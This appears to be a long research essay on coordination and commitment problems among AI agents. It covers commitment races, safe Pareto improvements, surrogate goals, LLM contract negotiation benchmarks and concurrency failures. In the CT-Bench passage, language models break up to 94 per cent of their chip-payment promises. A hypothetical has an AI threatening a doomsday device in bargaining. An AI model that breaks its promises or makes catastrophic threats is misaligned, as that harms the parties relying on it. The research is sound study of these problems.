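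Copying helps the format agents much less. Suppose each program writes its own preferred format 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies a simulation of the other. Each agent's chain of simulations is about equally likely to end in A or B, and the two chains run independently, so the files match only about half the time. The files would always match if both programs simply wrote A, but the agents would first have to agree on A.

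Reading another agent's program is also hard. No general method can work out what every program will do, and trained neural networks are especially hard to read. Lin and colleagues therefore write each agent's strategy as ordinary code. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes one in response, and improves it using the results of play and tests for coding errors. They report that this method solved several small coordination games and a foraging task on a grid. But it improves one program while holding the other fixed, so it doesn't address the problem of two agents committing at once. The language model can also misread code, which may lead an agent to cooperate with a program that will defect.

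### What the commitment folk theorem leaves open

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a commitment folk theorem for two-player games. It states that conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player can secure alone.

The proof works much like the program that compares text. Each player commits to doing its part in a particular outcome if the other has made the matching commitment, and otherwise to limiting the other to the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. If both expect this outcome, neither gains by committing to anything else.

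In the format game, each agent can guarantee itself an average of 1.2, whatever the other does. For example, the first agent can write A with probability 2/5. It then averages 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 if the second writes A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 if the second writes B. Conditional commitments can therefore support a match on A, a match on B, or a fair coin toss between them. They can also support wasteful outcomes, such as a scheme in which the files match only 60 per cent of the time and each agent averages 1.5.

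Agents using conditional commitments still have to agree on an outcome. If the first agent's commitment specifies A and the second's specifies B, neither condition is met and each agent punishes the other. In this game, punishing means insisting with probability 3/5, as in the mixed equilibrium, so each agent averages 1.2. That is better than the 0 they get when two deposits collide, but no better than they would do without commitments.

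Conditional commitments create this difficulty even in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium without them. With them, the players can sustain mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. They can also sustain a deal in which both cooperate 60 per cent of the time and the first player alone defects the rest of the time. The first then averages 3.4 and the second 1.8, which the second should accept if the alternative is 1. A mirror-image deal favours the second player. If each player commits to the deal that favours them, the commitments don't match and both players defect. Conditional commitments therefore remove the incentive to betray an agreed deal, but create a battle of the sexes over which deal to make.

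### The price of backing out

The other approach is to let agents withdraw. How much they lose by withdrawing affects both how persuasive a commitment is and how much damage a clash does.

*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) builds on Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 finding that a negotiator's share rises with the amount it would lose by abandoning a demand. As in the models of uncertain commitment, two negotiators make demands at the same time and, if these clash, each holds firm or concedes, but here both know from the start what they would lose by backing down. In the simplest version, they divide 100 points, and a negotiator that concedes incurs a penalty of *k* points for every point it gives up.

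Suppose *k* is 1 for both negotiators, and the first demands 80. The second could settle for 20, but does better by demanding 41. The demands exceed the total of 100 by 21. If the second backed down, it would receive 20 and pay 21, so it would rather get nothing. If the first backs down, it receives 59, pays 21 and keeps 38, so it concedes. Its extreme demand failed because it left the second too little to cover the cost of backing down.

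Dutta shows that in equilibrium the demands add up to exactly 100, and the costs of backing down limit how uneven they can be.

| First negotiator's cost per point | Second negotiator's cost per point | First negotiator's possible shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
| 9 | 9 | 47 to 53 |
| 30 | 10 | 73 to 76 |

A larger penalty for backing down increases a negotiator's bargaining power, and larger penalties on both sides narrow the range of possible agreements. This should make coordination easier, but it also makes mistakes harder to repair. Suppose two negotiators are dividing 100 points, and each demands 60 because they wrongly expect the other to settle for 40. If the penalty is 1 point for each point conceded, either can concede 20, lose another 20 to the penalty and still keep 20. If it is 9 points for each point conceded, the same concession would carry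 a penalty of 180, so both hold firm and get nothing.

The format agents face a starker version of this trade-off. A deposit must be greater than 2 to persuade a follower, but with a deposit that large, neither agent will withdraw after a clash.

### Commitments that expire

An expiry date limits the damage from a clash by making it temporary. In the version of the format game where agents try again each night and each delay takes away a tenth of a match's value, permanent commitments lead to permanent failure 12 per cent of the time. If commitments expire after three nights, permanent failures disappear. But because a clash now does less damage, each agent commits 65 per cent of the time instead of 34, and clashes become more common, at 42 per cent. The average payoff barely changes, rising from 1.98 to 1.99.

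A commitment that expires soon is also easier to wait out. Suppose the second agent is sure it will get its own way once the first agent's commitment ends. After three nights, a match on B is still worth 3 × 0.9³, or 2.19, more than the 2 it gets by following now. The first agent would need to bind itself for four nights to bring this value below 2. If both agents made commitments of that length, a clash would reduce the value of the eventual match by about a third.

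Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, found that expiring commitments can work very well when negotiators also know whose turn it is. In their model, two negotiators take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Before each proposal, both can pay a small cost to commit to a minimum share for that round only. Companies might do this by giving their negotiators new limits before each meeting.

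The proposer has no reason to commit, because it can see the responder's minimum and decide what to offer. The responder therefore commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait, and they agree immediately. If a one-round delay reduces a deal's value by a tenth and negotiations can last very many rounds, the proposer gets about 47 per cent and the responder about 53 per cent when commitment costs are close to zero.

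In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, by contrast, both sides tried to claim everything and often ended in conflict. Miettinen and Perea say that commitments lasting into later rounds would cause inefficiency in their model too. But expiry does not fully explain the difference, because commitments in their model never fail and the fixed order of proposals, which the format agents don't have, already gives the negotiators different roles.

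A notice period also lets an agent leave a commitment, but gives the others time to respond first. In FRAIL, depositors who had to give one or three rounds' notice before withdrawing still kept many banks solvent. Notice is less useful after a clash, because both agents must wait before they can fix the mistake.

### Detecting clashes before commitments bind

A commitment can be easier to revoke in some situations than in others. For example, the third party holding the format agents' deposits could return them only if the agents' commitments clashed. A commitment made by only one agent would then be fully binding, while clashing commitments would return the agents to the original game.

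In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, this raises the average payoff from 1.58 to 1.75. More rounds can raise it further. The agents try again whenever both or neither commit, and play the original game only after the last round.

| Arrangement | Chance that each agent commits in the first round | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deposits, one round | 47% | 1.58 |
| Deposits returned after a clash, one round | 69% | 1.75 |
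| Deposits returned after a clash, two rounds | 84% | 1.96 |
| Deposits returned after a clash, three rounds | 96% | 2.00 |

Safer commitments encourage the agents to insist, so they clash more often. Their average payoff rises towards 2, the follower's payoff, but never reaches the 2.5 they would get from a coin toss, however many rounds they have.

A proposed protocol for commitment races avoids repeated clashes by giving the agents different roles. A registry records when each agent publishes a commitment and holds the commitment open for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. This decision can depend on an earlier publisher's decision, but not on a later publisher's.

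Suppose the first format agent publishes a commitment to A at one second past nine. The second publishes a commitment to B a second later, before it has seen the first. Both then have an hour to notice the conflict. The second agent seals the decision "withdraw if the first agent keeps its commitment." The first keeps its commitment, so the second withdraws and writes A, and the merge works. The seals stop the agents from starting a new race to announce that they will not withdraw. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent has reason not to leak its own decision.

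The agents can also use the hour to look for a better deal, which is useful if they chose their original commitments in a hurry. But the protocol works only if agents cannot easily bind themselves elsewhere, because an agent that wants an immediate commitment would otherwise avoid the registry. The second agent could also keep its conflicting commitment and hope that the first gives way, especially if the second wants a reputation for never giving way.

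The agents would still race to publish first, although the loser would give up only one point instead of the whole merge. The registry could remove this incentive by drawing lots among commitments that arrive within the same hour. Each agent would then average 2.5 points, as with a coin toss.

The registry's operator also has to be trustworthy. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators can abuse their position on blockchains, shared ledgers that can enforce commitments automatically. Those who order the transactions can see what others have committed to do and insert their own transactions just before or after. An operator of the format agents' registry could similarly sell the first place in the queue.

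### Keeping the demands but avoiding the fight

None of these designs guarantees that agents will agree, but a safe Pareto improvement makes disagreement less harmful. It changes how agents will play so that none of them ends up worse off than under the original way of playing, however that would have turned out.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016. He and Vincent Conitzer formalised the broader idea in 2022.

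Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units, and each may insist on 60 or settle for 40. If both settle, they split the total evenly. If both insist, they fight a war that destroys 60 units. Each is equally likely to win the remaining 40, so each averages 20. They could agree beforehand to simulate the war instead and give the simulated winner all 100 units. The loser still gets nothing, but the winner gets 100 instead of 40, so each averages 50 when both insist.

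If the systems make the same demands as before, neither can lose from this agreement, because it saves 60 units when they would have gone to war and otherwise changes nothing. The systems don't have to agree on what counts as fair, which is an advantage over remedies that require a shared standard.

The improvement can also be partial. In DiGiovanni's example, two systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands an equal say, while the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause that applies only if the other has one too. Under these clauses, they keep their original demands, but if the demands clash, both try to take control without using the device. The conflict is still dangerous, but they have ruled out its worst outcome.

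### Whether agents would agree to the substitute

The main difficulty is that a less destructive fight may encourage agents to demand more. Before the agreement in the 100-unit example, insisting on 60 was worthwhile only if the other system was less than one-third likely to insist. With the simulated war, insisting is always worth 10 units more than settling. Two systems that both use the simulation still get 50 units each. But if a system locked in its demand because it was counting on the simulation, and its opponent also insisted but refused to take part, they would end up in a real war.

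*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) sets out conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part. Its fallback leaves each agent at least as well off as fully conceding would. An agent can also limit the other side's temptation to insist by refusing any fallback that is better for the other side than conceding. In the example, each system would then get 40 after a clash, so a system certain that its opponent would insist would gain nothing by insisting too. A less certain system would still find insisting more attractive than before.

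An agent might also protect itself by taking part only if the other side's demands don't depend on its participation. DiGiovanni distinguishes this from a stricter test, which compares the demands with those the other side would have made if it had known in advance that the agent would refuse. For example, the other side might demand 60 per cent whether or not the agent participates, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected a refusal when it set the demand. That demand passes the weaker test but fails the stricter one. Researchers have not settled which test is necessary.

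The results of DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that agents commit at the same time, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and do not expect agents that refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against those that accept it. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that one of the published algorithms offers its fallback too freely and so invites exploitation. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not confirmed it.

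Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One agent might want the simulated winner to take everything, while the other wants an even split after every clash. Choosing between these rules is another bargaining problem, although the conditions DiGiovanni and colleagues set out are meant to prevent a deadlock.

Oesterheld has raised the more basic objection that an arrangement can be better for everyone than the default without being the option each agent should prefer. One system might do better by refusing the simulation and publicly committing to a larger demand. The comparison with the default also depends on assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond, such as those in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). In the 100-unit example, the claim that nobody loses assumes that the systems would insist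 in the new game exactly when they would have insisted in the old one.

Some of these commitments may need less verification in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards. Agents play a substitute game and then carry out whichever real outcome its result specifies. A surrogate goal may also be easier to verify. An agent gives its successor a new goal, such as keeping a worthless token safe, so that others will threaten the token instead of something valuable. The successor must concede as readily to protect the token as it would to protect what the agent cares about. An opponent then has no reason to change its demands, and if it carries out its threat, it destroys only the token.

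However, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that only its surrogate goal will be at risk, has less reason to moderate them. If this is right, delaying all commitments could do harm. Developers might also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values under any circumstances.

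### Planned tests of safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks careless early commitments could prevent them from doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans, in its April 2026 agenda, to test how current models handle these choices. Some tests would check whether models endorse irreversible commitments that rule out a later improvement, or fail to suggest an improvement when one would clearly help. Others would check whether models understand safe Pareto improvements, reason correctly about other parties' incentives, and look for relevant information before committing.

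The tests would begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and finally to more realistic simulations. The researchers also want to see whether giving models written material on the subject improves their answers. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail about the workflow and which answers should count as clear mistakes.

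DiGiovanni says current models have mostly seemed poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, but he calls the evidence anecdotal. He also accepts that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones.

### Contracts between language-model agents

There is more evidence on simpler conditional commitments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could negotiate contracts and benefit from them. In its benchmark game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and one player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and otherwise scores nothing.

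In the main version, players can promise to give each other chips for moves but can break these promises later. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal without help. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only the blue player needs help.

The researchers compared these promises with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before moving.

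- **Coded trading contracts** list the squares each player will pay for, and software makes the payments. A player that cannot pay scores zero.
- **Plain-language trading contracts** consist of the negotiation itself. Another language model reads the conversation each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- **Coded points contracts** transfer up to 20 points from one player to the other when a player reaches the goal.

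Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3) each played against copies of themselves. Without contracts, players broke an average of 32 per cent of their promises to pay, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

Trading contracts written in code raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with these contracts, 61 per cent with no contract, and 46 per cent with contracts written in plain language.

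The negotiations were the same for both kinds of trading contract, so discussion alone does not explain why the coded contracts worked better. The amount promised does not explain it either, since both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game on average. Players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to make further trades, and those with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many as those with coded contracts. They also cited the existing contract in 94 per cent of their refusals, compared with 74 per cent under coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that players with plain-language contracts relied too heavily on them. The explicit list of squares in a coded contract may have made the missing ones easier to notice.

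Contracts sometimes led to unbalanced deals. On boards where only the blue player needed help, coded trading contracts raised its average score by 68 per cent but gave the red player no significant gain. Red had the stronger position but failed to use it, and 49 per cent of these contracts assigned the same number of squares to each player. Points contracts were much less even, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one player received any points from the other.

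Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and five of the six played each board only once with each type of contract. The experiment also provides little evidence about collisions, because both players had to accept the same contract before it took effect. If they could not agree within eight turns, they played without one. A test of collisions would let each player bind itself to its own terms before seeing the other's.

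## Telling the failures apart and choosing a remedy

Contracts helped the players in CT-Bench, who would otherwise have broken many of their promises. Contracts would help two format agents much less, because each only needs to know what the other will write. Political scientists drew a similar distinction in the 1980s, when they asked why some treaties need inspectors and others hardly need supervision.

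### Agreements that enforce themselves

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that states coordinate when they want to avoid the same outcome, and collaborate when they want a joint gain that each is tempted to undermine. A convention is enough for coordination because the agreement enforces itself, but collaboration needs ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. Stein's examples include air traffic and radio conventions for coordination, and the Cold War SALT arms limitation agreements for collaboration.

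Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating every problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. He found that coordination problems lead to different institutions than prisoner's dilemmas do, and that these institutions also differ in stability and adaptability. But he saw the two games as complementary.

Many negotiations contain both a coordination problem and an enforcement problem. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that there are almost always several ways to write a treaty, and that states disagree about which is best. They first have to choose a version, which resembles a battle of the sexes, and then keep each other from cheating on it, which resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

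Fearon also showed that a long future affects the two stages in opposite ways. It makes cheating less attractive, because a cheat has more future cooperation to lose, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them. Suppose the second format agent could accept A from tonight onwards, but considers refusing for one night, which would lose it 2 points. If refusing has a one-in-four chance of making the first agent switch to B for good, it gains the second agent an average of a quarter of a point on every later night. That outweighs the loss only if the merges go on for more than eight further nights. Two agents with many merges ahead of them may therefore take longer to agree on a format, even though neither would break the agreement.

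### Missing information and missing commitment

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when some settlement would leave both better off than war would. He found essentially two explanations. States may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping the settlement.

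The format agents also have private information, since each knows what it is about to write, but when only one of them speaks, it has no reason to lie. A state, by contrast, may get better terms by exaggerating its determination, so its rivals have reason to doubt what it says. If neither side can be trusted to keep a settlement, a commitment device might help, but better information will not.

Three tests can help to separate these cases.

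1. If someone announced a plan, would each agent want to follow it without a penalty, as long as it expected the others to follow it?
2. Does the failure end when the agents can talk?
3. Does the failure continue after the plan has become common knowledge?

Anyone who knows the payoffs can apply the first test on paper, but the other two require a trial. The table shows all three tests applied to the format agents, Diamond's bank with 100 depositors, and the prisoner's dilemma.

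| | Format agents | Bank run | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Both write A | Only those who need money withdraw | Both cooperate |
| Change in payoff from departing alone | −3 or −2 | −$0.53 for a patient depositor | +1 |
| Does talk end the failure? | Yes, if one agent speaks | Not reliably | Not in theory |
| Does it continue once the plan is common knowledge? | No | Not if depositors trust one another to follow it | Yes |

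Failed talks are weak evidence of a real conflict, so one test is not enough. In a bank run, depositors would all be better off following the plan, but talk may not stop the run because a promise to stay is not self-signalling. The agents may only need something more convincing than words, such as a guarantee or a certified total of other people's commitments.

The plan also passes the first test only if the bank is sound. In Diamond's example, each dollar left in the bank's projects grows to $2. If it grew to only $1.20, the $68 remaining after 25 people withdrew would become $81.60, and each of the 75 patient depositors would get about $1.09 by waiting. They could get $1.28 by withdrawing, so they should run even if they expect everyone else to stay. In this example, the plan works only if each dollar grows to at least $1.41. The queue outside the bank would look the same whether or not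 the bank was sound, so a regulator would have to inspect its assets to tell the two cases apart.

### When the tests give no clear answer

Talking sometimes ends failures that, in theory, it cannot. In experiments on promises, people often keep their word even when they would do better by breaking it. So two players in a prisoner's dilemma who talk and then cooperate may still have had a real temptation to defect, and their cooperation could break down when the stakes rise or the players change.

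A failure that continues after everyone has seen the plan is also ambiguous. Aumann's hunters may both know of a plan to hunt the stag and still hunt rabbits, because each needs to be seven-eighths sure that the other will follow the plan, and knowing about it may not make them that sure.

An agent may also understand the plan and refuse it to get better terms later. If the second format agent keeps writing B, it loses 2 points a night, but the one-night payoffs leave out what it hopes to win from future merges. The agents have not made an agreement, so a penalty for breaking one would be useless. They need a way to choose between A and B.

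The third test also assumes that the announced plan is the right one. If agents ignore a plan because it overlooks a cost only they know about, an outsider could easily mistake their good judgement for a refusal to cooperate.

### One speaker or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared play without messages to play in which one player could announce a planned move, both could do so at the same time, or both could do so in three successive rounds. Messages significantly increased the frequency of equilibrium play, and one-way messages worked best. Two-way messages left more conflict than one-way messages, but one round still helped and three rounds helped more.

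The format game shows why a second speaker can make matters worse. If only the first agent speaks, the files always match. If both name a format at the same time, they follow the messages when these agree and otherwise play the original game. Each would like the other to give way, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each names its own favourite 69 per cent of the time. The files then match 70 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without messages. Three rounds of messages raise this to 80 per cent.

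In that game, both agents know all the payoffs. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied players who don't. In York, 144 students played 20 rounds in pairs, with changing partners, each choosing between two options. When both chose the same option, a player earned £1 if it was their favourite and either 65p or 90p if it wasn't. Only that player knew which lower amount applied to them. In some sessions, one or both players could first announce this lower amount, truthfully or not.

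Ideally, the player who loses less by giving way would do so. But a self-interested player with a value of 90p should claim to have 65p, hoping that the partner will give way. Listeners should realise this and ignore the message, so one-way talk should achieve nothing.

About 80 per cent of announcements were true. Players matched 69 per cent of the time with one speaker, 63 per cent with two and 52 per cent with none. A lone speaker who truthfully announced 90p usually gave way, and one who truthfully announced 65p usually got the preferred option.

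With two speakers, the announcements sometimes gave no guidance. When both players told the truth, they matched 80 per cent of the time if their values differed. If their values were the same, neither had an obvious reason to give way, and they matched only 52 per cent of the time, the same rate as without messages.

Cabrales and colleagues conclude that hearing from everyone is not always most efficient. The evidence that messages help is stronger than the evidence that one speaker is better than two, since the six-point gap between one speaker and two was barely significant even in the last five rounds. Players also had little temptation to lie, because a successful lie earned them only 10p more. Agents bargaining over larger sums may be less honest, which would give listeners less reason to believe a lone speaker.

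With one-way talk, the agents must also decide who speaks. The format agents get 3 for speaking and 2 for listening, so they could race to announce instead of racing to commit. Clashing announcements do far less harm than clashing commitments, because either agent can still change its choice.

### Committees and unilateral moves

Industries often settle such clashes by talking until somebody gives way. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared three ways to choose a shared technical standard. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and one firm commits in the hope that the others will follow. In a hybrid, firms can both negotiate and commit on their own.

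Farrell and Saloner (1988) found that a committee is more likely than the market to produce a shared standard and, though slower, still does better after allowing for the value of speed. Surprisingly, a hybrid that lets firms commit unilaterally while the committee is sitting does better than the committee alone. Banning those commitments would therefore leave firms worse off, even though the commitments can collide.

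A version of the format game shows how the hybrid can win. Suppose the agents have three days to settle on a format, and each day's delay reduces the value of a match by a tenth. If they don't, they play the original game on the fourth day.

In the committee, the agents meet daily, and each either insists or concedes. They agree if exactly one concedes, and otherwise meet again the next day. With unilateral moves, each agent decides daily whether to post a permanent deposit, and if both post one on the same day, the merge never happens. In the hybrid, they meet daily, and after a failed meeting each can post a deposit that evening. The table gives the results when both agents randomise in the same way.

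| Arrangement | Settled on the first day | Files eventually match | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral moves only | 49% | 71% | 1.71 |
| Committee only | 31% | 87% | 1.94 |
| Hybrid | 57% | 83% | 1.99 |

The committee starts slowly because each agent insists at the first meeting 81 per cent of the time. But it ends in a match more often than deposits do, because a clash at a meeting wastes only a day, while a clash between deposits is permanent.

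The hybrid gives the agents a quick way out of a stalemate. After a failed first meeting, exactly one of them posts a deposit 47 per cent of the time, and the other follows its lead. Both post deposits 14 per cent of the time. These collisions explain why the hybrid produces slightly fewer matches than the committee, but its matches come sooner and are worth more.

As in the one-night game, the option to commit cannot leave either agent worse off in this equilibrium. An agent that posts no deposit gets 2 if the other posts one, and otherwise expects 1.78 from waiting until the next day.

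This counts against a rule that agents who only lack a shared expectation should never bind themselves. A commitment can be useful after talks have stalled. It is much riskier when the agents don't yet know they disagree, because a message might have solved the problem. The hybrid's advantage also depends on each agent judging correctly how likely the other is to commit.

Farrell and Saloner found that the hybrid behaves more like a committee as coordination becomes more important relative to conflict. Likewise, if each agent in the example values its less preferred format at 2.8 instead of 2, its chance of posting a deposit after a failed first meeting falls from 38 to 19 per cent.

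Their model has two participants who know each other's payoffs. Larger committees can be far slower. Farrell and Klemperer cite work by Jeremy Bulow and Klemperer, who found that delays can become very long when participants gain nothing from conceding until others concede too, as in a body that needs near-unanimity. They also cite Timothy Simcoe's study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Simcoe found longer delays where participants had more commercial interests at stake.

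Delay may help a committee choose well if the backers of a better proposal hold out for longer. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) compared this benefit with the time lost. An immediate random choice can do better or worse than a committee, but a neutral party that breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. A match on either format is worth 5 points in total, so the format agents have nothing to learn from delay and should toss a coin at once.

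### Shared signals and turns

A coin toss works without enforcement because, once both agents see heads and know that heads means A, each does best by writing A. Agents can use any signal they both see, such as whether the date is odd or even. They have to agree in advance what the signal means, but they may find this easier than agreeing on a format because neither knows which of them the signal will favour. The date is less useful for this because both agents can look it up before they negotiate.

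Signals can help even when each agent sees only part of them. In a game of chicken, suppose each driver gets 6 if both swerve, 7 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 for swerving while the other goes straight, and 0 for a crash. A public coin toss to decide who goes straight would give each driver 4.5 on average. A mediator can do better with private instructions. The mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability (both swerve, only the first goes straight, or only the second goes straight) and tells each driver only their own move.

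A driver who is told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, so going straight yields 7 and swerving yields 6. A driver who is told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction, so swerving yields 4 on average and going straight yields 3.5. Each driver therefore does best by obeying and averages 5.

Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Cabrales and colleagues list several experiments in which recommendations or communication helped people reach one. The drivers have to trust the mediator to draw fairly and to keep each instruction private. If a driver told to swerve learned that the other had also been told to swerve, that driver would do better by going straight. Private instructions would not help the format agents, because a public coin toss already gives them the highest possible total.

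Taking turns is simpler when the agents meet repeatedly. If they write A tonight and B tomorrow, and each values a point tomorrow at 0.9 points today, the first agent gets 4.8 over the two nights and the second gets 4.7. If they wrote A both nights, they would get 5.7 and 3.8. Taking turns shrinks the gap between them from 1.9 points to 0.1, so neither has much reason to fight over who goes first.

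The agents could still lose track of whose turn it is. If one counts a failed merge as a turn and the other doesn't, each will expect to use its own format the next night. They can avoid this by assigning turns by date.

### Copies that cannot talk

Two copies of one language model may share an expectation without any signal. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested this in August 2026 with thirteen models. Each agent played each game once, without communicating, and knew only the payoffs and that its counterpart ran on the same model. The researchers changed the order of the options between trials so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination.

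They scored each result on a scale where −1 is the worst possible total payoff, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best possible total payoff. In the format game, each agent averages 1.2 at that equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible score in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did so less consistently, scoring between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes and two other games. With the format game's payoffs, agents with those scores would match roughly three-quarters of the time.

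Smaller open models varied far more. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes, equivalent to matching about 6 per cent of the time in the format game. Its copies would have done much better by choosing at random. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, so a developer would need to test the particular model in the relevant type of game.

Most of the models also scored above equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent would gain by defecting. This complicates the first test. Copies may cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does, or because they have learned to cooperate out of habit. An observer who saw only their success might mistake the dilemma for a coordination problem and leave out penalties for defecting. The arrangement could then fail when a copy met a different model.

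Shared identity helped much less in larger groups. In games between two teams of two or three agents, most of the open models did worse than the equilibrium in most games with two options, and nearly all did with three. The researchers did not test the two strongest models in teams because it would have cost too much, so current frontier systems may not fail in the same way. Even so, success between two copies is little reason to leave out a communication channel for a group of six.

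### Agents working from old information

Some failures among software agents look like disagreements but happen because one agent changes something another is relying on. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026), an ICML paper, describes two agents working on the same program. The first reads a file and begins writing code that uses the function f_A. Meanwhile, the second renames the function func_A. Each agent has done its job correctly, but the program crashes because f_A no longer exists.

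Programmers call it a stale read when an agent acts on information that was correct when read but has since changed. In a lost update, two agents edit copies of the same file and whichever saves last erases the other's work. An agent may also act on a message before a correction arrives, or after someone else's action has made the message outdated.

Language-model agents are particularly likely to act on outdated information because they may think for minutes before acting. Suppose another agent changes a shared file at random, once every ten minutes on average. An agent that reads the file and then works for two minutes has an 18 per cent chance of finishing with an old version. If ten other agents each change the file at that rate, the chance is 86 per cent. A more capable model would still face this problem unless it worked faster or checked the file again.

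The format agents could fail in the same way. Suppose both follow a public notice that names the format for the night. The first agent reads "A" at nine o'clock, the administrator changes the notice to "B" a minute later, and the second agent reads it after that. They choose different formats even though both wanted to match and followed the notice. A deposit on A would make things worse, because it would keep the first agent from changing its file when it learned of the correction.

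The remedies come from database design. A lock stops anyone from changing the notice until both agents have written their files. With validation, the agents work without a lock, but each checks before saving whether the notice has changed and starts again if it has. Version numbers let the agents confirm that they are following the same version of the notice. Validation suits the agent with one colleague, which would have to repeat its work about one time in five. With ten colleagues, the agent would need more than seven attempts on average, so it would do better to lock the file or work on a separate part of the program.

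Locks can themselves cause deadlock. The forks in the dining philosophers problem are in effect locks, and the agents can deadlock when each holds one while waiting for another. The usual solution is a convention that every agent acquires locks in the same order.

*Position* claims that many apparent coordination failures are really timing problems. Its example is convincing, but the share of failures caused by timing is unknown. The reported failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent for popular multi-agent systems include every cause of failure, and current benchmarks do not separate bad timing from bad reasoning. Developers can check their own systems by running the same task with the agents working one at a time. If the failures disappear, timing is the likely cause.

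### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

An agent often has to respond before it knows what went wrong, and either talking first or threatening first could be a mistake. The table gives illustrative losses for the first format agent after it receives the wrong file.

| | Misunderstanding | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Talk first** | 0 | 2 |
| **Threaten first** | 6 | 1 |

Talking clears up a misunderstanding at no cost, but lets a real opponent gain time. Threatening limits the loss in a real conflict, but can turn a misunderstanding into a fight. Let *p* be the probability of a misunderstanding. Talking loses 2(1 − *p*) on average, and threatening loses 6*p* + (1 − *p*). Talking is better when

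2 − 2*p* < 1 + 5*p*, or *p* > 1/7.

The agent should therefore talk first even if it thinks a real conflict is five times as likely as a misunderstanding. Threatening in a misunderstanding leaves it 6 points worse off than talking would, while talking in a real conflict leaves it only 1 point worse off than threatening would.

Let *m* be the extra loss from threatening when there is only a misunderstanding, and *r* the extra loss from talking when the conflict is real. Talking is better when *p*, the probability of a misunderstanding, exceeds *r*/(*r* + *m*).

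| Change to the losses | Talk first if a misunderstanding is at least this likely |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The agent can withdraw a mistaken threat, so it loses 2 instead of 6 | 33% |
| Talking in a real conflict loses 10 instead of 2 | 60% |
| A threat hardly works in a real conflict, and loses 1.9 instead of 1 | 2% |

A revisable threat is safer, so the agent needs less evidence before making one. An agent under attack may be right to threaten at once, because a delay could be very harmful. If a threat would work no better than talk even in a real conflict, the agent should always talk first.

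Talking can also change the agent's estimate. Suppose the agent initially thinks a misunderstanding and a real conflict are equally likely. A partner that never saw the proposal would send the wrong file half the time, and one that was holding out would send it 90 per cent of the time. After one wrong file, the chance of a misunderstanding is still 36 per cent, so the agent should talk.

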